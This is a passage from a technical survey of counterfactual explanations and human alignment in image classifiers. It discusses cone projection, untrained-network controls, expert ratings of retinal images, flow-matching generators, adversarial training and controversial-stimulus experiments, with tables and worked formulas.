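| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.9% | 0.84 | 0.66–0.76 | 0.84 | 0.65–0.76 |
| AlexNet | 63.3% | 0.99 | 0.32–0.43 | 0.98 | 0.03–0.10 |
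| U-Net (trained on noisy images) | not reported | 0.99 | 0.36–0.57 | 0.95 | 0.05–0.30 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 87.8% | 0.95 | 0.28–0.54 | 0.83 | 0.01–0.20 |
| Swin-L | 87.3% | 0.90 | 0.30–0.64 | 0.71 | 0.01–0.28 |
| SimCLR | 74.2% | 0.45 | 0.07–0.20 | 0.57 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Untrained AlexNet | 0% | 0.00 | 0.14–0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.04 |

With cone projection, which borrows a robust classifier's gradient, 90% of Swin-L's images reached the target class, but the oracles agreed on only 30% to 64% of them. Without it, Swin-L still assigned 71% of its images to the target class, but the oracles' agreement fell to between 1% and 28%. Cone projection makes no difference to the robust classifier, because the borrowed gradient is its own.

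### The untrained network

The last row, for an untrained network, is the most informative. The network had learned nothing about leopards, and it assigned none of the pictures made for it to the target class. Yet the trained oracles assigned 14% to 23% of these pictures to that class. Without cone projection the figure was at most 4%, so nearly all of the change came from the helper. Someone who saw only the successful pictures might have concluded that the untrained network had learned what a leopard looks like.

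The formula for cone projection explains this result. An untrained network's gradient is essentially a random direction, and in a space with so many dimensions it is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the robust classifier's gradient. Each step then consists of 0.87 parts noise and 0.5 parts robust gradient. The diffusion model probably removes much of the noise and keeps the part that looks like an animal.

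The control also allows a rough estimate of how much a trained classifier adds. The next table compares the oracles' judgements of three sets of pictures, one made with Swin-L's gradient without the helper, one with the helper and the untrained network, and one with the helper and Swin-L.

| Oracle | Swin-L, no helper | Helper and untrained network | Helper and Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
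| AlexNet | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| U-Net | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

In every row, the last figure is larger than the sum of the other two, so the helper alone doesn't account for all of it. This may be because Swin-L's gradient partly aligns with the robust classifier's, which would let more of the robust gradient through the cone. That would be modest evidence that Swin-L responds to some of the same visible features. The figures are rough, though, because they vary widely between the six original classes.

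Väth and colleagues recommend rejecting every picture that the tested classifier doesn't assign to the target class. Programs should include this simple check, which would remove all the pictures made for the untrained network but only one in ten of those made for Swin-L. The remaining Swin-L pictures could still combine a faint pattern that flips the label with visible spots that come from the helper, and the check doesn't identify which part of a picture changed the label.

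To find that out, a researcher could remove the faint part of the change, keep the visible part and run the classifier again (smoothed counterfactual searches have a similar aim). If the label went back to "cheetah", the spots weren't the reason for the flip. Researchers could also publish the untrained network's pictures next to the real ones, so that readers could see how convincing the helper is by itself.

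### Is the classifier or the generator at fault?

Väth and colleagues argue that the low oracle scores shouldn't count against the method. In their view, the scores show that most classifiers rely on features that aren't important for the class, so users should trust those classifiers less. The results without cone projection partly support this. The oracles accepted 65% to 76% of the robust classifier's pictures but at most 30% of any other classifier's. Every classifier steered the same diffusion model, so the difference must come from the classifiers.

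However, the gradient shows only which changes raise a classifier's score most quickly. A classifier may depend on an animal's coat in ordinary photographs and still be easier to flip with a faint pattern. The low scores show that such a pattern can flip the classifier, which is important for security, but not how the classifier normally recognises leopards.

The scores also depend heavily on the method. Adding cone projection raises Swin-L's lowest oracle score from 0.01 to 0.30. The choice of target matters too. For less closely related pairs, such as cheetah and pizza, Swin-L's target accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.55, and its oracle scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.30. Swin-L was the same network throughout, so these differences do not reflect changes in its concepts.

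SimCLR is a clear example of a failure that may have little to do with concepts. It learned its features without labels and is more accurate than AlexNet and the robust classifier. Yet fewer than half of its pictures reached the target class, and the share rose when Väth and colleagues removed the helper. They suspect that SimCLR's gradient often conflicts with the robust classifier's, so a compromise between the two suits neither network. If they are right, the low score measures how well the two networks work together.

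### Why other classifiers are weak judges

An oracle classifier can easily judge thousands of pictures, but it may make the same mistakes as the classifier under test. All the oracles here were trained on ImageNet, so they could have learned the same shortcut features. If a picture gains a typical background for the target class, all of them might assign it to that class even when a person would not. An adversarial example for one classifier may also flip the oracle's label, as Ilyas and colleagues found with other networks.

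Without cone projection, the robust oracle assigned only 1% of Swin-L's pictures to the target class, but ConvNeXt-L assigned 28%. The more likely explanation is that Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L respond to some of the same faint features. Augustin and colleagues found hardly any visible change in pictures of this type, and both Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet. A less likely explanation is that ConvNeXt-L, which is a better classifier than the oracle, detected real changes that the oracle missed.

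An oracle can also be too strict. The robust classifier labels only 57.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, so we can't expect it to recognise every good picture of a leopard. It is therefore fairer to compare a score of 0.30 with 0.58 than with 1. The fairest comparison would be with the oracle's accuracy on real photographs of the same target classes. The robust classifier also helped to make the pictures, which is another problem with using it as an oracle.

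Automatic measures of realism aren't a good substitute either. The most common one, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the statistics of a trained network's activations on two sets of pictures, and lower values mean the sets are more alike. Väth and colleagues compared the altered pictures with the originals, so a method could get an excellent score by changing nothing. The untrained network's pictures scored 1.18, close to trained AlexNet's 1.16 and better than the robust classifier's 1.87. Augustin and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the altered pictures with real photographs from a separate group of classes that includes the targets. This tests whether the pictures have acquired features of the new classes, but not which network supplied those features.

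### Asking eye doctors

Medical images allow a better test, because experts can judge whether a picture shows a disease. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) applied diffusion and cone projection to photographs of the retina. The classifiers were built to detect diabetic retinopathy, which damages the blood vessels of the eye. The method added signs of the disease to healthy retinas and removed them from diseased ones.

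In the first test, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw three pictures at a time for up to 20 seconds. Two were real and one was generated, and all three belonged to the same class. The participants picked out the generated picture 36.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%), compared with 33.3% for guessing. The ophthalmologists spotted 90.4% of the pictures made with an older method, which changes the image directly without a diffusion model.

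The results were worse for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. Experts identified the generated scans more often than they would have by chance. In an earlier study with a different type of generator, *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning*, five ophthalmologists distinguished real from generated OCT scans 76.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two reached 98% and 94%, partly by looking at the background instead of the retinal layers.

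The second test by Ilanchezian and colleagues is more relevant to concepts. Five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 generated photographs as healthy or as having retinopathy that needs a referral. They graded 81% of the real photographs correctly, and their grades matched the target class for 78% of the generated ones. So in most cases the experts' label changed along with the classifier's, which doesn't happen with adversarial examples.

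The two percentages are close, but the test was small. Given 81% on the real pictures, the confidence interval allows for anything from about 64% to 88% on the generated ones. The researchers had also removed generated pictures that the classifier didn't assign to the target class with more than 50% confidence, then chosen from the rest those that more than five participants in the first test had taken for real. The result therefore describes the method's best pictures. It is good evidence that signs of disease are recognisably present or absent in these pictures.

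The retinal images are weaker evidence about what the classifier uses. When Ilanchezian and colleagues used only the normal classifier's gradient, healthy retinas gained hardly noticeable lesions, much as Swin-TF had hardly changed the ladybug. Clear lesions appeared only when the robust classifier was added. When the goal was to make diseased retinas look healthy, the diffusion model removed lesions even with only the normal classifier guiding it. This might mean that the classifier responds to lesions, but a diffusion model may also smooth away small spots regardless of the classifier. Replacing the normal classifier with an untrained network would have been a useful control here too. If ophthalmologists had still called many of the pictures diseased or healthy as requested, that would have shown that the other networks were producing the changes.

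The amount of visible disease also depended on how strong the researchers made the pull towards the original image. A weaker pull produced more and larger lesions, but even at the strongest of the main settings, the classifier classified nearly all the altered healthy retinas as diseased. The size of the lesions therefore does not measure how much damage the classifier needs to see before it classifies a retina as diseased.

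A feature's absence from the counterfactuals also doesn't show that the classifier ignores it. In an earlier version of the work, *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023) generated counterfactuals for the most advanced stages of the disease. The images usually gained a few scattered haemorrhages, but no large bleeds or scars from laser treatment. The researchers think this is probably because their data contained few advanced cases. A generator can't easily produce features that were rare in its training data, even if the classifier would respond to them.

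### Faster generators

Newer methods replace diffusion with flow matching, which trains a network to move points from one distribution to another. During training, the network receives a point on the straight line between a starting point x₀ and an end point x₁, (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, and learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀. To transform a new input, the program follows the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1.

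*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies a flow to the compressed codes that an image generator uses to represent pictures. Half of each "leap" moves the code in a direction that removes information about the current class, and the other half moves it back while adding information about the target class. The program makes many small leaps, which normally stop having any effect once the classifier outputs the target class.

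Cao and colleagues noticed that stopping there can give poor examples. If the classifier's decision boundary is in the wrong place, a picture just beyond it may not look like the target class. They therefore offer a second version that adds more target information after the label has flipped, and they call its results "reliable". To test both versions, they trained a classifier on a fifth of a collection of galaxy photographs. It reached 81.1% accuracy. They then added altered pictures to its training data, labelled with their target classes. The full set of ordinary counterfactuals lowered the accuracy to 79.7%, while the full set of "reliable" ones raised it to 82.4%. (Training on all the real photographs gave 85.3%.)

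The second version produces better examples of the target class, which makes it useful for training. But its images are worse evidence about the classifier, because part of the change happens after the classifier has already changed its label. Someone who wants to know where a classifier starts labeling galaxies as spiral needs the less attractive image at the boundary.

A more basic problem is that the flow learns what each class looks like from real pictures labelled by the classifier. Suppose one classifier recognises huskies by their faces and another by the snow around them, but both label every training picture identically. The two flows would have the same training data, so they would move pictures in the same directions. The leaps could still stop in different places, but the kind of change would not show which classifier used faces and which used snow.

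*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow model to transform the pixels of the original picture directly into the counterfactual. It pairs each training picture with a similar one from the target class and trains the model to turn the first into the second. A second loss term, weighted by λ, rewards the model for changing the classifier's label. On CIFAR-10, the classifier assigned every generated picture to the target class, and *CounterFlow* used about one nine-hundredth of the computation of a recent diffusion method.

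Two control experiments by Sevellec and colleagues show that the tested classifier may contribute little. In the first, they set λ to zero, so the flow received no gradient from the classifier, which only sorted the training pictures into classes. Still, 68.9% of the generated pictures reached the target class. In the second, they deliberately damaged the classifier by leaving out a standard step that rescales its input. Its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 86.3%, but all the pictures still reached the target class, and their realism score only rose from 62.5 to 64.0 (lower is better).

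Sevellec and colleagues treat the second result as a strength because the method works even for inaccurate classifiers. But if accurate and inaccurate classifiers produce equally convincing pictures, a convincing picture is not evidence that the classifier is accurate, which is a concern when the pictures are meant to explain the classifier. The scores describe whole sets of pictures, so individual pictures might still differ in informative ways, but someone would have to compare them to find out.

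They also recorded the classifier's label along the path from the original picture to the final one. In most of their examples, the label flipped early and the remaining steps made the object look more convincing. Most of what a viewer notices in the final picture may therefore have appeared after the flip. Showing the first picture that received the new label next to the final one would show how much changed after the flip.

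### Doing without a generator

One response is to keep the generator but tie it more closely to the classifier. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) work with the numbers in the classifier's last layer before the scores, where the boundary between two classes is flat. They move an image's numbers straight across this boundary, then train a network to turn the result back into an image. The method has an advantage over a generator with its own internal code because it defines the change in the classifier's own numbers before generating an image.

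The drawing network can still change the label by adding invisible noise. Chowdhury and colleagues' network learned to do this when they rewarded it for staying close to the original photograph. They had to replace this reward with one that also compares the picture with real members of the target class. This made the images more plausible, but it gave the network another source of information about what the target class looks like.

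In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) propose dropping generative priors. They argue that using a generator to explain a classifier means explaining one black box with another, so nobody can tell whether a change in the image reflects the classifier, the generator's training or an accident of the search. A realistic tumour may be useful for teaching, but an auditor wants to know which changes are enough to make this particular classifier label an image as showing a tumour.

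The method starts with scans in which the classifier reports a tumour. It covers parts of each scan with a flat value, usually zero, to find a smallest set of pixels that is enough to keep the label. To alter a negative scan, it finds the most similar positive scan and collects the brightness values of that scan's important pixels. It then changes the pixels in a small rectangle of the negative scan step by step towards those values. If the label doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle.

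Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that classifiers had labelled negative. The better version of their method changed the label of 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin photographs while keeping them within a chosen distance of the originals. Two generative methods changed the pictures much more. Some of the diffusion model's outputs showed a completely different brain or lesion, and the other generator's outputs looked suspiciously alike.

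In this method, every altered pixel has a known source, and the same input always gives the same result. The method copies brightness values without their arrangement, so a viewer sees a lighter or darker patch rather than a tumour. If that patch is enough to change the label, the classifier doesn't need the shape of a tumour to report one, at least in that scan. A generative method would probably have drawn a convincing tumour in the same place, hiding the problem.

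The method itself relies on unusual images, because a scan with most of its area covered looks very different from the scans the classifier trained on. The pixels that are enough to keep the label in a covered scan might matter less in a complete one. The method also needs a varied collection of positive scans to copy from. Kelly and colleagues haven't yet tested whether clinicians can use the altered patches to find a classifier's mistakes.

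## Do robust classifiers sort images as people do?

Robust classifiers avoid most failures like the altered panda, and their gradients contain visible features. Both properties suggest that robust training brings a classifier's categories closer to human ones. There is good evidence that it does so to some extent, but large differences remain and are clearest when two robust classifiers disagree.

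### What adversarial training guarantees

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the standard way to make a classifier robust. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss L low, where the loss is high if the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability. Adversarial training solves a harder problem:

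min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, for example all those that move no pixel value by more than 8 steps out of 255. The program trains on each picture as follows:

1. Change the picture at random within S.
2. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value has gone past the limit, put it back at the limit.
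4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times (seven times for CIFAR-10, with steps of 2).
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture, which keeps its original label.

The usual loss is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. If the loss for a picture stays below log 2 (about 0.69) for every change in S, then p(y) stays above one half, so no change in S can flip the label.

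This guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, but steps 2 to 4 may find only a local one. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks are unlikely to do much better, but acknowledged that there could still be a few isolated changes that produce much higher losses.

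The guarantee also covers only the pictures on which the worst-case loss is low. Their robust CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but only 45.8% under the strongest attack.

The choice of S matters most for the question of whether classifiers have learned human concepts. Adversarial training relies on the human label staying the same throughout S, and it does not directly constrain how the classifier labels pictures outside S. A photograph of a lion is far from any photograph of a ship by the measure used to define S, so the method does not directly specify where the boundary between lions and ships should be.

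### Which features survive

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used a toy problem to show how robust training changes the features a classifier relies on. In this problem, the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features equals 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, so the average has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time.

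Ordinary training therefore relies on the weak features. An attacker who shifts each of them by 0.06 moves their average from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The same shift can't change the sign of the strong feature, so robust training relies on that feature and reaches only 95% accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, on this data, any classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is right at most 19% of the time under this attack.

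Robust training thus discourages a network from relying on faint cues, but the cues that remain may not be the ones people use. A network could still identify a husky by the snow behind it, because no small change to the pixels would remove the snow.

Tsipras and colleagues also studied real networks. When they drew the gradient as a picture, an ordinary network's gradient looked like noise, while a robust network's followed edges and other visible parts of the object. They then altered photographs by much more than the training limit. The photographs altered for ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the originals, but those altered for robust networks often looked like members of another class. The researchers judged both results by eye and described the work on gradients as exploratory.

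*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) later compared each network's gradient with the direction that would make a picture more probable given the training data. The resemblance grew with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declined. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) found that the link also runs the other way, since training classifiers directly to have meaningful gradients made them more robust.

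### Changing what people see

Altering an image along a gradient that looks meaningful to researchers might still have little effect on how other people label it. Gaziv and colleagues tested this in their nine-label experiment with 119 participants, and found that alterations made with robust networks often changed people's answers. The team limited the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures to 30, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the whole picture, that is a change of about 20 steps per value on the 0-to-255 scale used in image files. Two ordinary ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

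At this limit, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the researchers aimed for a particular target class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Moving a picture the same distance towards real photographs of the target class had no such effect, so the changes made using the robust network were unusually efficient at altering what people see. Most of the pictures made with the network aren't adversarial examples, because the human label changed too.

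The network had trained on changes no larger than 3, a tenth of the distance used in the experiment, so its resemblance to people extends well beyond the range its training covered. But people needed about twice as much change as a second robust network did before their answers shifted equally often. The robust network must therefore switch labels before people do on many pictures along these paths.

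This experiment is a fairly lenient test of whether the two categories match. Each alteration adds more and more of what one network uses as evidence for "dog". If people use some of the same evidence, enough of it will change their answer too, even if their boundary is in a different place.

The type of robust training matters too. Gaziv and colleagues found that images altered using a network changed people's answers much more effectively when the network had been trained against changes limited in Euclidean distance than when the limit applied to each pixel.

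### Setting two models against each other

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed a harder test. A controversial stimulus is an image built so that two models confidently give it different labels. For models A and B and labels a and b, the search maximises

c(x) = min{ p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

where p_A(a) is the probability that model A gives to label a. Suppose A gives 0.9 to "7" and 0.05 to "3", while B gives 0.8 to "3" and 0.1 to "7". The four terms are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, so the score is 0.8. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise the score.

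At least one of the two models must be wrong about such an image, whatever it shows. Unlike ordinary attacks, the search therefore doesn't have to assume that the human label has stayed the same. People only need to label the finished image.

Golan and colleagues compared nine models on handwritten digits. Thirty people saw 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones, and rated from 0% to 100% how likely each digit was to be present. They could rate every digit 0%, so they never had to name something they didn't see. A second experiment, with 60 people, compared seven models on the CIFAR-10 classes.

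When both models were ordinary classifiers, the images usually looked like nothing recognizable, so both models were wrong. When an ordinary digit classifier faced one trained against changes of limited Euclidean distance, the images contained traces of a digit, and people tended to choose the same digit as the robust model. Across all the CIFAR-10 images, the two robust classifiers predicted people's ratings better than the ordinary ones did.

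In each experiment, another kind of model predicted people's answers better than the robust classifiers did. For digits, the best was a generative model that learns what each digit looks like and chooses the one that best accounts for the image. For CIFAR-10, it was a hybrid that learns both to label images and to judge how probable they are. But the hybrid did no better than the robust classifiers on the controversial images alone, and an ordinary classifier did best on ordinary photographs.

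To judge these scores, we need a noise ceiling, which is the highest agreement with people that any model could reach given how much people disagree with each other. Golan and colleagues estimated a lower bound for it by correlating each person's ratings with the average ratings of everyone else. Every model scored significantly below this bound in both experiments.

### A thousand disputed pictures

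Searching over pixels for an image that two robust classifiers label differently often produces something unrecognisable. Such an image shows that the models are wrong about meaningless patterns, but not that they draw the line between lions and ships in the wrong place. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts the search to pictures that an image generator can produce.

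They used BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, which turns 128 random numbers and a set of class weights into a picture. The search adjusted those 128 numbers and two more that controlled the blend of the two target classes. In each round, it made 22 candidate pictures, scored them, and shifted its next candidates towards the better ones, for up to 500 rounds. The score, which it tried to make as low as possible, was

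−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

Here f₁(A | x) is the probability that the first classifier gives to class A, and f₂(B | x) is the probability that the second gives to class B. The score approaches zero only when the first classifier is nearly certain of A and the second is nearly certain of B. This method needs no gradients, so a classifier can't do well just by having gradients that are hard to follow.

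The four classifiers were ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, which are convolutional networks, and ViT-B and Swin-L, which use self-attention. They were trained on images whose pixel values could each be changed by up to 4 steps. They correctly labelled between 71.0% and 79.7% of ordinary photographs, and between 42.2% and 62.3% under a strong set of attacks.

Four classifiers make six pairs. For each pair, the researchers used all 56 ordered combinations of two classes from a list of four animals, such as the lion, and four vehicles, such as the race car. They kept the three most controversial pictures for each combination, which gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 pictures.

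Sixty participants each judged 168 pictures without a time limit, and ten people saw each picture. They chose between the two classes in dispute and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. There was no option for "neither", so the answers don't show what people would have called a picture if they could have given any answer. But people agreed with one another far too often to have been guessing.

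### How the noise ceiling works

The lower bound of the noise ceiling uses the majority vote of the other nine people to predict each participant's answer. If eight of the ten people call a picture a lion, this method predicts those eight correctly and the other two wrongly, so it scores 80%. If people split five to five, the other nine always vote five to four for the answer the participant didn't give, so the method scores zero.

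The upper bound includes the participant's own vote and counts a tie as half right, so the two bounds differ only on evenly split pictures. For the full set they were 85.9% and 88.1%, which means people split evenly on only about 4% of the pictures.

A single person's answer is less reliable than the majority's. Two participants who saw the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time on average. The table compares these figures with the models' results.

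| What predicts a participant's answer | Pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Those built to set it against another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | The same pictures | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Those built for two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| Each of 17 other robust classifiers | All 1,008 | 60.7–73.2% (average 67.3%) |
| One other participant | All 1,008 | 81.3% |
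| Majority of the other nine people | All 1,008 | 85.9% |

### An average that had to be 50%

The 50% in the first row is no better than a coin toss, but the experiment's design partly forces this result. If ResNet-101 labels a picture "lion" and Swin-L labels it "race car", a participant who has to choose one of these labels agrees with exactly one of the models. The two models' agreement with people must therefore add up to 100% on the pictures for any pair.

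Each classifier belongs to three of the six pairs, and every pair has the same number of pictures. The four classifiers' scores must therefore average exactly 50% however people answer, even if everyone answers at random or one classifier matches people almost perfectly. The observed scores were 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%.

The design doesn't force the four scores to be so similar. Suppose people had sided with ResNet-101 86% of the time against each rival, and had split evenly between the other classifiers. ResNet-101 would have scored 86%, and the others (14 + 50 + 50) / 3 = 38% each. The four scores would still average 50%, but ResNet-101 would clearly be the most human-like.

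Reznik and colleagues ran a simulation to check that their experiment could detect a classifier that sorts images as people do. They treated one classifier's predictions as the preferences of the average person, added enough randomness to match the real disagreement among people, and generated artificial answers for the same pictures. The classifier behind the answers scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. They got similar results for all four classifiers, so the experiment would have detected a human-like one.

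Across the individual pairs of classifiers, the share of answers that favoured one model over its rival ranged from 42.1% to 57.9%, and no pair differed reliably from an even split. So no classifier did very well against one rival and very badly against another. Unclear pictures don't explain the near-even results. On pictures that all ten people labelled the same way, the four classifiers scored between 45.3% and 54.5%. When participants said they were certain, the scores were between 48.0% and 52.6%.

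People usually had a clear opinion about these pictures, and they disagreed with each classifier's confident label on about half of the pictures that targeted it. This is strong evidence that none of the four classifiers shares the human boundaries between these classes. It doesn't show how often the classifiers disagree with people in general, because the search looked for pictures on which at least one classifier had to be wrong.

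### Models that the search didn't target

The pictures made for two classifiers can also test a third, and here the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. The four classifiers agreed with people much more often on pictures that didn't target them, so many of the errors must be specific to the targeted network.

The 17 other robust classifiers provide the best evidence of a more general gap. The search hadn't used any of them, yet they agreed with participants 14 percentage points less often than participants agreed with one another (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). These classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so robust training hadn't given them a common set of boundaries either.

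The size of this gap depends on the pictures. Robust classifiers labeled all of them differently from one another, and other networks with similar training may do poorly on the same pictures. The gap would probably be smaller on a random set of generated pictures.

More robust classifiers did not sort images noticeably more like people, but with 17 models, all fairly robust, a modest relationship would be easy to miss. The study also didn't include any ordinary classifiers, so it can't show whether robust training made these models sort images more like people, though the earlier experiments suggest that it probably did.

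Reznik and colleagues' results conflict less with those of Gaziv and colleagues than they seem to. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, people had to respond to evidence that one network had added to a picture, which requires only that people and the network share some of that evidence. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, people had to decide between two networks that weighted the evidence differently. When Reznik and colleagues took confidence into account, they found a weak but reliable correspondence with people for the two convolutional networks, which fits partial overlap. All their classifiers had also been trained with a limit on each pixel value, the type of limit that Gaziv and colleagues had found less effective at changing what people see.

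### Classifying by generating

If adversarial training says too little about pictures far from the training photographs, a model that learns what whole images look like might do better. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned image generators into classifiers to test this. To label a picture x with a diffusion model, a program adds noise to it and asks the model to restore it, once for each class, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". It chooses the class y that gives the smallest average error:

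E[ wₜ · ‖x − x̂(xₜ, y, t)‖² ]

Here xₜ is the picture at noise level t, x̂ is the restored picture, and wₜ sets how much each noise level counts.

The results were compared with 85,120 answers from 90 people who were shown pictures from 16 broad classes. The pictures included sketches, silhouettes, distorted photographs, and images with the shape of one object and the texture of another.

Shape bias is the share of answers that match a picture's shape, among all answers that match either its shape or its texture. It ignores pictures where the model's answer matches neither, so a model can have a high shape bias while getting most pictures wrong.

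Error consistency measures whether a model and a person are right and wrong on the same pictures, after allowing for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a person and a classifier are each right on 80% of pictures, and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 80%, then κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. κ doesn't measure whether they give the same wrong answer.

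The generator Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, slightly above the human average of 96%, and its error consistency of 0.31 was the highest any model had reached. Jaini and colleagues suggested that learning to remove noise might lead a model to focus on the overall structure of a picture. When they trained and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 with this type of noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, closer to the human average, but its error consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.18, meaning its errors became less like people's.

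### Good concepts or poor eyesight?

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, offer a simpler explanation for Imagen's success. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. They tested whether shrinking pictures would also help a version of CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP labels a picture by finding the description that fits it best.

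The table combines their results with those of Jaini and colleagues.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, one prompt per class | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per class | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| Larger open version of CLIP | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
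| The same, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| The same, pictures blurred | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

Blurring the pictures alone raised CLIP's error consistency above Imagen's and its shape bias to the human level. The network didn't change, so it can't have learned new concepts. Its mistakes became more human-like because the blurred pictures were closer to what people had seen. The participants had viewed each picture for only 200 milliseconds, which is too short for human vision to pick up fine detail well. The amount of blur that worked best for CLIP was also close to the amount that best matched human sensitivity at that duration.

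This result is a warning about the benchmark as well as a finding about Imagen, because part of what looks like a difference in concepts is a difference in how much image detail the classifiers receive. Generative training may still have contributed. Stable Diffusion received pictures at 512 by 512 pixels and still had a shape bias of 93%, so shrinking the input can't be the whole explanation for generators in general, although Stable Diffusion's compressed internal code may also discard some detail.

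Wolff and colleagues also calculated that the highest possible error consistency on this benchmark, the noise ceiling, is 0.674, well above the 0.43 that people reach with one another. As with the majority votes, a good summary of the whole group can predict individuals better than another individual can. Even the blurred CLIP is still far below the noise ceiling.

In the two CLIP rows from Jaini and colleagues, using 80 descriptions for each class instead of one raised accuracy from 55% to 71% but lowered shape bias from 80% to 57%. A vision-language model's apparent preference for shape therefore depends partly on how the labels are worded.

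*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) extends the comparison to models that give written answers to questions about pictures. It compares their answers with those of ten people on pictures in which shape and texture conflict, and counts every answer other than the shape as an error. Its error consistency therefore partly measures shape bias again, and isn't independent evidence that such a model categorises as people do.

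### Mixing the two kinds of training

Imagen, CLIP and ordinary classifiers differ in size, design and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of generative training. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept everything else fixed. They trained networks of one design with 11 mixtures of two goals: predicting a picture's label and judging how probable the picture is. A weight α runs from 0 (label only) to 1 (probability only).

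The networks were compared with people on six benchmarks, including judgements of gloss, uncertainty about ambiguous photographs, and the parts of a picture people find most useful for recognising it. A mixture was closest to people on all six. The best α was usually 0.5 or 0.6, but ranged from 0.3 for the useful parts to 0.8 for uncertainty.

The comparison with α = 0 is more informative because it shows that some generative training helps even when the design and data stay the same. The poor results at α = 1 are less surprising on tasks that require labels, because that network never learned any. But shape bias kept rising as α increased, reaching nearly 70%. The researchers left out the score at α = 1 as unreliable.

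This result is compatible with Wolff and colleagues' conclusion that generative training may not be necessary for human-like behaviour, although the two seem to conflict. Blurring can bring a classifier closer to people without generative training, and generative training can help without extra blur. The mixed networks still had lower error consistency than Imagen. Nobody has yet tested large generative classifiers on pictures like those of Reznik and colleagues. Such a test would show more directly whether the classifiers' boundaries match human ones.

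### Between a duck and a rabbit

Ambiguous pictures offer another way to locate a boundary. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, used Stable Diffusion to make 300 pictures between a duck and a rabbit by blending the numerical codes for the two prompts. A mixing ratio m gives the rabbit's share of the blend. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers, which in simplified form is

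P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(m − m₀)))

The boundary is at m₀, where both answers are equally likely, and β describes how sharply the answers change there.

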